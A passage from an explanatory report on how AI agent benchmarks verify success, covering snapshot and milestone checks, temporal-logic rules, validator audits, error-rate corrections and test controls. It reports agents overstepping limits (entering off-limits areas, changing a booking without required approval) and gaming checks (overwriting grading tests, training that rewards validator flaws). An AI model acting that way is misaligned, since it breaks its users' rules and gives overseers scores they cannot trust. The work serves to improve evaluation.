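Without an event log, a validator can take extra snapshots while the agent works. Two runs that match at every snapshot still get the same verdict, even if they differ in between. If the snapshots are T seconds apart and the hole in the cabin wall lasts d seconds, with d less than T and the timing random, the chance of catching the hole is d/T. Snapshots taken once a minute have a one-in-three chance of catching a hole that lasts 20 seconds. Snapshots taken every second would catch it, but a ten-minute run would then produce 600 of them, each of which might cover millions of blocks.

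Milestones like MineExplorer's need less data because the validator looks only for chosen intermediate results. They also allow credit for partial progress. In a simulated laboratory task from *SciHorizon-eLab* (2026), robot-control models completed the whole procedure in at most 3.3 percent of attempts but reached 42.5 percent on a measure of individual steps.

OSWorld-Pro shows how much work detailed milestones can take. Wang and colleagues divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals and had people label which subgoal each step of a run served and whether it made progress. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours. The researchers used the labels to check the verdicts of model judges, not to train them. The best judge was right 94.1 percent of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6 percent for a second human. Judging the whole set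 once cost about $250. The judge was much worse than people at deciding whether a single step had made progress.

The extra detail exposed behavior that a final check would miss. In one run, Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

Milestones also build a particular route into the validator. If the task is "collect 20 oak logs," a milestone such as "stands next to an oak tree" would penalize an agent that fetched the logs from a chest. Wang and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only tasks whose subgoals have to happen in order.

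### Rules for the whole run

Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL is a language for writing rules about a run's full sequence of tool calls. Each entry in the sequence has the tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position. The language builds on *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every point from here on," and F means "now or at some later point." One of the paper's rules is:

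G(search → F cite)

A citation must eventually follow every search. The checker goes through the calls in order and, at each search, looks for a later citation. The sequence "search, read, cite" satisfies the rule, but "search, cite, search" breaks it because no citation follows the second search.

The paper's appendix, however, defines the basic test, whether the agent called a given tool, over the entire run. Taken literally, that definition would let "search, cite, search" pass because it contains a citation. Anyone who writes a rule should therefore try it on a few short sequences with known verdicts before relying on it.

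For the shed, AgentLTL has a direct test of order:

not Called(break) or Before(confirm, break)

Here the `confirm` call succeeds when the player agrees, and the `break` call destroys a block. The first half of the rule is necessary because `Before` is false if either call is missing, so on its own it would fail an agent that never touched the shed. `Before` also compares only the first use of each tool, so an agent with permission to remove the shed could then demolish the barn without violating the rule. To catch this, the author would need a custom test that matches each building with its own confirmation.

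AgentLTL's score is the weighted share of rules that the agent followed:

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules).

An agent that ignores the confirmation rule but follows nine others of equal weight scores 0.9. A validator should make a rule that important a separate condition for passing.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on procedures built from simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right final answer in 94.4 percent of runs but passed only 15.3 percent of the checks on the overall order of its calls. The wrong order did no damage in this test because each tool returns the same output for the same input whenever the agent calls it. A rule about call order is worth writing when the order matters to someone, as it does to the owner of the shed.

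A checker can also apply some rules before each call runs and block calls that would break them. When it blocked a call with a warning and let the agent try again, compliance rose for five of the seven models. Gemma-4-31B's score rose from 0.79 to 0.96. Blocking doesn't work for rules that require something to happen eventually, because the agent may still comply later. It also has risks, such as leaving a job half done.

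Someone who knows the work has to write all these rules, and a mistake in a rule can make the score wrong. *MANTRA* (2026) generates such checks automatically and used them to test six models on 285 tasks. Weaker models often changed a record before reading anything, and two snapshots could miss this error if the final record was correct.

### Tasks whose result reveals the method

A tester can sometimes avoid recording the run by designing a task that the agent can complete only by breaking a rule. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents look for a secret string in a computer system and are told which parts are off limits. The string is always in an off-limits part and can't be guessed, so any agent that produces it has broken the rule, and the validator only has to compare two strings. The success rate is a lower bound on the rate of violations, because an agent can enter an off-limits part and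 still not find the string. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) applies the idea to ordinary office work, with tasks that an agent can't fully complete if it follows the rules.

In Minecraft, mining obsidian requires a diamond pickaxe or better. A tester could put the only such pickaxe in a chest that the player has told the agent not to open, remove all other sources of diamonds and obsidian, and ask for one block of obsidian. If the block turns up in the agent's inventory, the agent almost certainly opened the chest. This tests whether the agent obeys a rule that keeps it from finishing its task, so the tester needs other tasks to measure how well it mines.

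### Asking the agent what it learned

Grading "locate the nearest chest" requires evidence of what the agent knows, and the simplest way to get it is to ask the agent. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Task2Quiz. Agents first carry out tasks in 30 text-based game worlds, then answer 1,967 questions about where objects are, how rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether things are locked or open. A program takes the correct answers from the game's data. If the agent never visited the room or opened the box in question, the program marks the question as unanswerable for that run.

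Task success was a poor predictor of quiz scores. GPT-5.1 completed 69 percent of the tasks and scored 50 percent on the quiz, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B completed 34 percent and scored 59 percent. The quiz scores aren't directly comparable, because an agent that explores less faces more unanswerable questions. Qwen may have gained points by recognizing what it couldn't know, rather than by learning more.

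The same method could cover most of the 55 finding and checking subtasks in Minecraft. After "locate the nearest chest," the validator would prompt the agent for the chest's coordinates and compare the answer with the world. After "check the inventory for oak logs," it would prompt the agent for the number of logs and check that against the snapshot. The agent would have to answer without its tools, or it could look up the answer during the quiz.

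The agent may also have known the answer before the run. Asking the same question before and after would show whether it learned anything, although the first question might prompt it to look for a chest it would otherwise have ignored. A quiz also needs questions with a right answer, and "Select suitable location to build the pyramid" has none until the player says what makes a location suitable.

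## How often are validators wrong, and how are they tested?

A validator can return the wrong verdict even when the snapshots contain all the information it needs. It may read the wrong file, reject an acceptable result that its author overlooked, or check for a condition that was already true before the agent started. Few benchmark teams publish their validators' error rates, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who rechecked other people's benchmarks.

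### Valid runs that failed

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* audited 150 public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet each labeled every run from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people, who did not see the models' labels, then labeled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed.

| Benchmark | What its checks read | Runs audited | Real failures | Valid runs rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear |
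|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files and application state | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answers, web addresses, page contents | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | The answer to a question | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs (15.3 percent) because the agent wasn't to blame. One broken task, in OSWorld, involved the computer's battery percentage, but the computer was a virtual machine with no battery. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from one search engine and a CAPTCHA from the next.

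OSWorld and WorkArena come closest to using pure state validators. OSWorld's checks rejected 8 valid runs out of 57 and WorkArena's rejected none out of 24, but the samples are small. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the rejection rates are roughly 7 to 25 percent for OSWorld and 0 to 14 percent for WorkArena, so the difference could be due to chance. It could also come from the tasks, since a desktop task often has several acceptable results, while a business form usually has one.

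The auditors could also be wrong, since they worked from screenshots and may have accepted a run that left a wrong value in a file. On the 104 runs that all four labelers reviewed, the share of verdicts considered wrong ranged from 7.7 to 20.2 percent, depending on the labeler. With screenshots, one model found 14 valid runs that had been rejected and the other found 10. Without screenshots, they found 8 and 6.

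Some validators become wrong after release. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks had broken because websites had changed their layouts, addresses or functions. The checks looked for page elements that no longer existed. The 2026 audit used a later edition, OSWorld-Verified, so the false fails it found had remained after repairs.

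*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate. It is a benchmark of 796 tasks on simulated copies of 35 services such as Gmail, Slack and Stripe. Code and a model each check the final state of every attempt, and the model compares the agent's database changes with those of a reference solution. In an early test of 19,850 attempts, the code rejected 561 that the model accepted. After a model reviewed a sample of these disagreements, the researchers estimated that the code had wrongly rejected about 415 attempts. For example, it rejected a message postponing a software deployment because the message contained the words "deploy tonight."

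Those 415 attempts are 2.1 percent of all attempts, while the audit's 15.3 percent is a share of failures only. About half of all attempts failed in MultiVerse's final experiments, so 2.1 percent of attempts would be roughly 4 percent of failures. The estimate also leaves out any valid attempts that both graders rejected.

### Failed runs that passed

The 150-run audit sampled only failures, so it could not detect false passes. To find those, a researcher has to recheck runs that passed or give the validator runs known to be bad.

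Zhu and colleagues tested τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with an agent that returned only empty responses. The agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. A real agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35 percent of the airline tasks.

The idle agent passed because some of the tasks are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask for a ticket change that the airline's policy forbids, in which case the database should stay unchanged. The validator read the database correctly, but an agent that refuses the request and one that ignores it leave the same data behind.

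The impossible tasks are worth keeping because agents need to know when to refuse. The author can require evidence of work, such as a lookup of the ticket and a message explaining the refusal. Reporting the impossible tasks separately would also stop them from inflating the main score.

Another remedy is to test each request in two worlds that need different responses. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 24 synthetic tasks, does this with unclear replies. In one task, an agent books a train and the system answers only "submitted," but the booking exists in only one of the two worlds. An agent that always books again ends up with two tickets in that world, while one that never checks ends up with none in the other. Across 15 models and 12 such tasks, agents completed 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect but only 14 of 180 when it hadn't. A benchmark that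 used only worlds where the operation had taken effect would have missed most of these failures.

τ-bench could pair its requests in the same way, with one ticket that the agent may change and one that it may not. An idle agent would still pass half of the runs but would never pass both runs of a pair.

Some validators read real evidence that doesn't prove the agent completed the task. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. One of its checks searched a database log for a command that attackers use to make the database pause. But the command could appear in the log without running, and Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated agents' performance by 32.5 percent. In another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, the agent could overwrite the tests that graded it and score 100 percent without completing a single task. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and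 found flaws in how seven of them judged success.

These cases show what a flawed validator allows, but they don't measure how often ordinary agents benefit from it. In MultiVerse, the code accepted 998 attempts that the model grader rejected, and a review found the model grader wrong in about half of those disagreements. If the code was wrong in the rest, it falsely passed roughly 475 attempts, or 2.4 percent of all attempts. Few of these would have affected the scores, because an attempt has to pass both graders.

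### What errors do to a score

Two numbers describe a validator's accuracy. Its *sensitivity* (Se) is the share of successful runs that it passes, and its *specificity* (Sp) is the share of failed runs that it fails. If the agent really succeeds at a rate p, the observed pass rate q is made up of the successes that the validator recognizes and the failures that it lets through:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p).

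Solving for p gives the corrected success rate:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. If Se + Sp = 1, the validator passes failed runs at the same rate as successful ones, and no correction is possible.

In the MineNPC-Task study, the agent passed 145 of 216 subtasks, so q is 67.1 percent. Mohan Doss and colleagues don't report how often their evaluator was wrong, so the error rates below are invented for illustration:

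- With Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95, p = (0.671 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85 = 73.1 percent.
- With Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.85, p = (0.671 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.80 = 65.2 percent.

The first validator understates the agent's performance, and the second overstates it. Both sets of error rates seem acceptable, but the corrected results differ by eight points.

If the 216 subtasks were independent, the observed rate of 67.1 percent would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and the corrected rate, which is divided by 0.85, would have a margin of about 7. The real margins are probably wider because the subtasks came from only eight players and several belong to the same request. If one player's world has no trees nearby, for example, a whole series of subtasks may fail together.

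The error rates need estimating too. Suppose people confirm 50 successful runs and the validator passes 45 of them. The estimate of Se is 0.90, with a confidence interval from about 0.79 to 0.96. Across that interval, with Sp fixed at 0.95, the corrected rate for MineNPC-Task ranges from 69 to 84 percent.

The effect of errors also depends on how good the agent is. The table uses Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.95 throughout.

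| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Passes that are false | Fails that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 51% | 1% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 95% | 85.8% | less than 1% | 67% |

Half of the weak agent's passes are false, which nearly doubles its score, and two-thirds of the strong agent's failures are false. Even a perfect agent would score only 90 percent, so a benchmark can appear to have difficult tasks left when most of the remaining failures are validator errors. The audit's 15.3 percent therefore applies only to the agents that produced those runs, and a better agent on the same benchmarks would probably have a larger share of false fails.

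A team that has audited its own runs can correct the score more directly:

p = q × (share of passes that are right) + (1 − q) × (share of fails that are wrong).

For example, suppose an agent has an official OSWorld score of 40 percent. If 14 percent of the runs marked as failures had actually succeeded, as in the audit, and every pass was correct, its true success rate would be 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.14, or about 48 percent. Any false passes would lower that figure, so an audit should sample both passes and failures.

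Validator errors can also change how agents rank, because agents solve tasks in different ways. Suppose two agents each succeed 60 percent of the time, but one usually builds walls from plain cobblestone while the other often uses mossy cobblestone. If a strict validator passes 95 percent of the first agent's successes, 80 percent of the second's, and no failures, the agents will score 57 and 48 percent. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity would not remove the gap.

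### A solution that must pass

The author can find many of these faults before grading any agent. A basic test is a *reference solution*, a recorded or scripted run that completes the task and so must pass. In AGIBenchmark, each reference solution takes 10 to 18 tool calls, uses only the tools available to the agent, and must earn full marks without a tool error. This kind of test would have exposed OSWorld's missing battery, and repeating it every month would reveal when a website had changed.

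To test the validators in MultiVerse, Yang and colleagues recorded a model completing each task with hints from a human annotator, then replayed each recording through the validators. They decided against solutions written by hand because the annotators already knew how they expected the task to go and relied on knowledge that an agent wouldn't have.

Testing a validator on a single reference solution doesn't show whether it accepts other good ones. In one MultiVerse task, a bakery needs an alarm early enough to prepare a delivery for 5 a.m. The reference solution sets it for 3:45, but the validators also accept 3:00. If the author had copied the reference time into the criterion, the validator would have rejected a sensible alarm. AGIBenchmark's four reviewers therefore wrote their own alternative solutions to look for conditions that were too strict. In Minecraft, an author could test the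 validator for "build a wall next to the house" with one wall along each axis and a third that includes blocks already in place.

### Wrong solutions that must fail

A validator that passes everything would also pass every reference solution, so testing one also requires *negative controls*, which are scripted runs that do the task wrong in a known way. AGIBenchmark has 147 negative controls, between four and ten per task. Its validators separately grade the final state, whether the agent followed the rules along the way, and the accuracy of the agent's report. Each control targets one of these three verdicts.

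One task is to book a train and a hotel for a conference and to rebook a return journey that no longer works. Its seven controls include an agent that keeps the old conference dates, one that does not change the return ticket, one that takes the first option on every list, and one that gives the wrong total in the itinerary. Another books a cheap first-class fare, which meets the time limits and the budget but breaks the travel policy.

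The first-class fare is a good control because it has only one thing wrong with it. If it also exceeded the budget, the run would fail even if the policy check did nothing. A control can't always isolate one check. The one that books the train a second time is meant to test the rules, but it leaves the traveler with two outbound tickets, so it also fails the check on the final state.

The same method works for the delivery of four cobblestones, which has two conditions: the agent loses four and the player gains four. In one control, the agent throws four stones on the ground and nobody picks them up, so only the player's condition should fail. In another, the agent keeps its stones while the player digs up four, so only the agent's condition should fail. A third control, in which the agent throws away four stones and the player digs up four others, would pass even though nothing was delivered,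 so the validator also needs an event log.

The simplest control is an agent that does nothing. In AGIBenchmark, the agent ends the run at once. In MultiVerse, it sends a fixed, uninformative reply and makes no tool calls, and it passed none of the 397 tasks researchers tried it on. In Minecraft, an idle bot should stand in the world for the full time limit. This is a stronger test than comparing the first snapshot with itself, because it also catches conditions that come true without the agent's help. For example, the bot might pick up an item drifting past on a stream, or the player might finish a wall alone.

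Controls catch only the mistakes their author thought of. To find others, AGIBenchmark compared its validators with a second set, which the coding assistant Claude Code wrote from the task descriptions. The two sets graded all 1,080 recorded runs and agreed on every verdict about the final state. They disagreed on 12 verdicts about rules or reports. The second set was wrong in nine and the original in three, where it had been too lenient. The agreement is only limited reassurance, because Claude Code had also helped write the original validators. If it misread a task description the same way both times, the two sets would agree on a wrong verdict.

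MultiVerse found faults by looking at disagreements between its code and its model grader, much as the OpenComputer team had done. After each round of repairs, Yang and colleagues replayed the reference solutions and regraded the final states they had saved. Saved snapshots let a corrected validator regrade old runs, so the agent doesn't have to run again. But most of these repairs loosened conditions that were too strict, and a loosened condition can start to accept failures, so validator authors should replay the negative controls as well as the reference solutions after a repair.

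### Building the world twice

All these tests assume that the task starts from the same state each time. If one agent starts with seven logs and the next with none, a fault in the setup can look like a difference in skill.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how 40 tasks involving files, email, calendars, reminders and notes on a real computer were built and checked. One model writes each task, including its starting state and its validator. A second model then has the environment rebuilt twice from a clean state and compares the two snapshots. It also checks that the task is complete, can be graded objectively by code, and is hard enough. Tasks that score too low go back for repair, which happened 2.67 times per task on average. An accepted task cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to build.

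The comparison can only detect differences that the snapshot records. For files, Liang and colleagues compare a code computed from every path and its contents, so any difference shows up. For notes they read only the titles, and for reminders only the names. Two builds whose reminders differ only in their due dates would therefore look identical. The calendar snapshot covers the 30 days from the current date, so a comparison made a month later would cover different events.

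The second model combines its four checks into a score out of 100 and accepts a task that scores above 80. Depending on the weights, a task could fail one check and still be accepted. A starting state that changes between builds is serious enough on its own to justify rejecting a task. However, Liang and colleagues had three human annotators review the accepted tasks and check, among other things, whether each was reproducible.

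In Minecraft, the author can run the setup twice and compare the starting inventories, the blocks around the work site, the contents of nearby chests and the game rules. These should match exactly. The cows' positions can differ, unless the task is to put one in a pen.

### Training on the verdicts

A pass or fail can also serve as a reward in *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior in rewarded attempts more likely. Microsoft did this with ThinkingBox, its benchmark that checks company databases after a simulated conversation. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports the results for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model.

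Microsoft trained the model for 50 steps on tasks outside the benchmark. Before training, it passed 38 of the 507 benchmark tasks on all 20 attempts. After training, it passed 107, more than Kimi-K3 and fewer than GPT-5.4 in the earlier comparison.

In one benchmark task, a traveler asks to switch a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the untrained model made the change without approval, refunded money and told the traveler it was done. The trained model left the booking and the payments unchanged in all 20.

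This is an improvement for the hotel, but an agent that did nothing would also have left the booking untouched. A grader would have to check that the trained model sought approval and told the traveler why the change had to wait to know whether it handled the request well. The rise from 38 to 107 is stronger evidence, because it covers the whole benchmark and most of its tasks require changes to the database. But the same kind of validator supplied both the rewards and the final score, so if it misses certain errors, training could raise the score without improving the work.

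A validator's flaws matter more in training than in testing. An agent that has never trained on a validator runs into its flaws mostly by accident, so they add a fairly steady error to the agent's score. Training favors whatever earns a pass, whether or not the work is right. Suppose 10 percent of a model's attempts succeed and another 2 percent pass because of a flaw. If a team trains the next model only on the passing attempts, as White and colleagues did with MineCollab, one in six training examples will be wrong. If exploiting the flaw is easier to learn than doing the task correctly, that share can grow with each round of training.

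False fails also harm training. A model that never receives a reward for a mossy wall will learn to avoid mossy cobblestone, even if the player would have liked it. If the validator rejects every valid solution to a task, the model learns nothing useful from that task.

An error rate measured before training may be far too low afterwards. A specificity of 0.95 on the original model's failures doesn't apply to a model that has since learned which failures pass. The team has to estimate it again by having people check a fresh sample of the trained model's passing runs. A second validator not used in training can help choose the sample, since runs that pass the first validator and fail the second are the most likely to depend on a flaw in the first.
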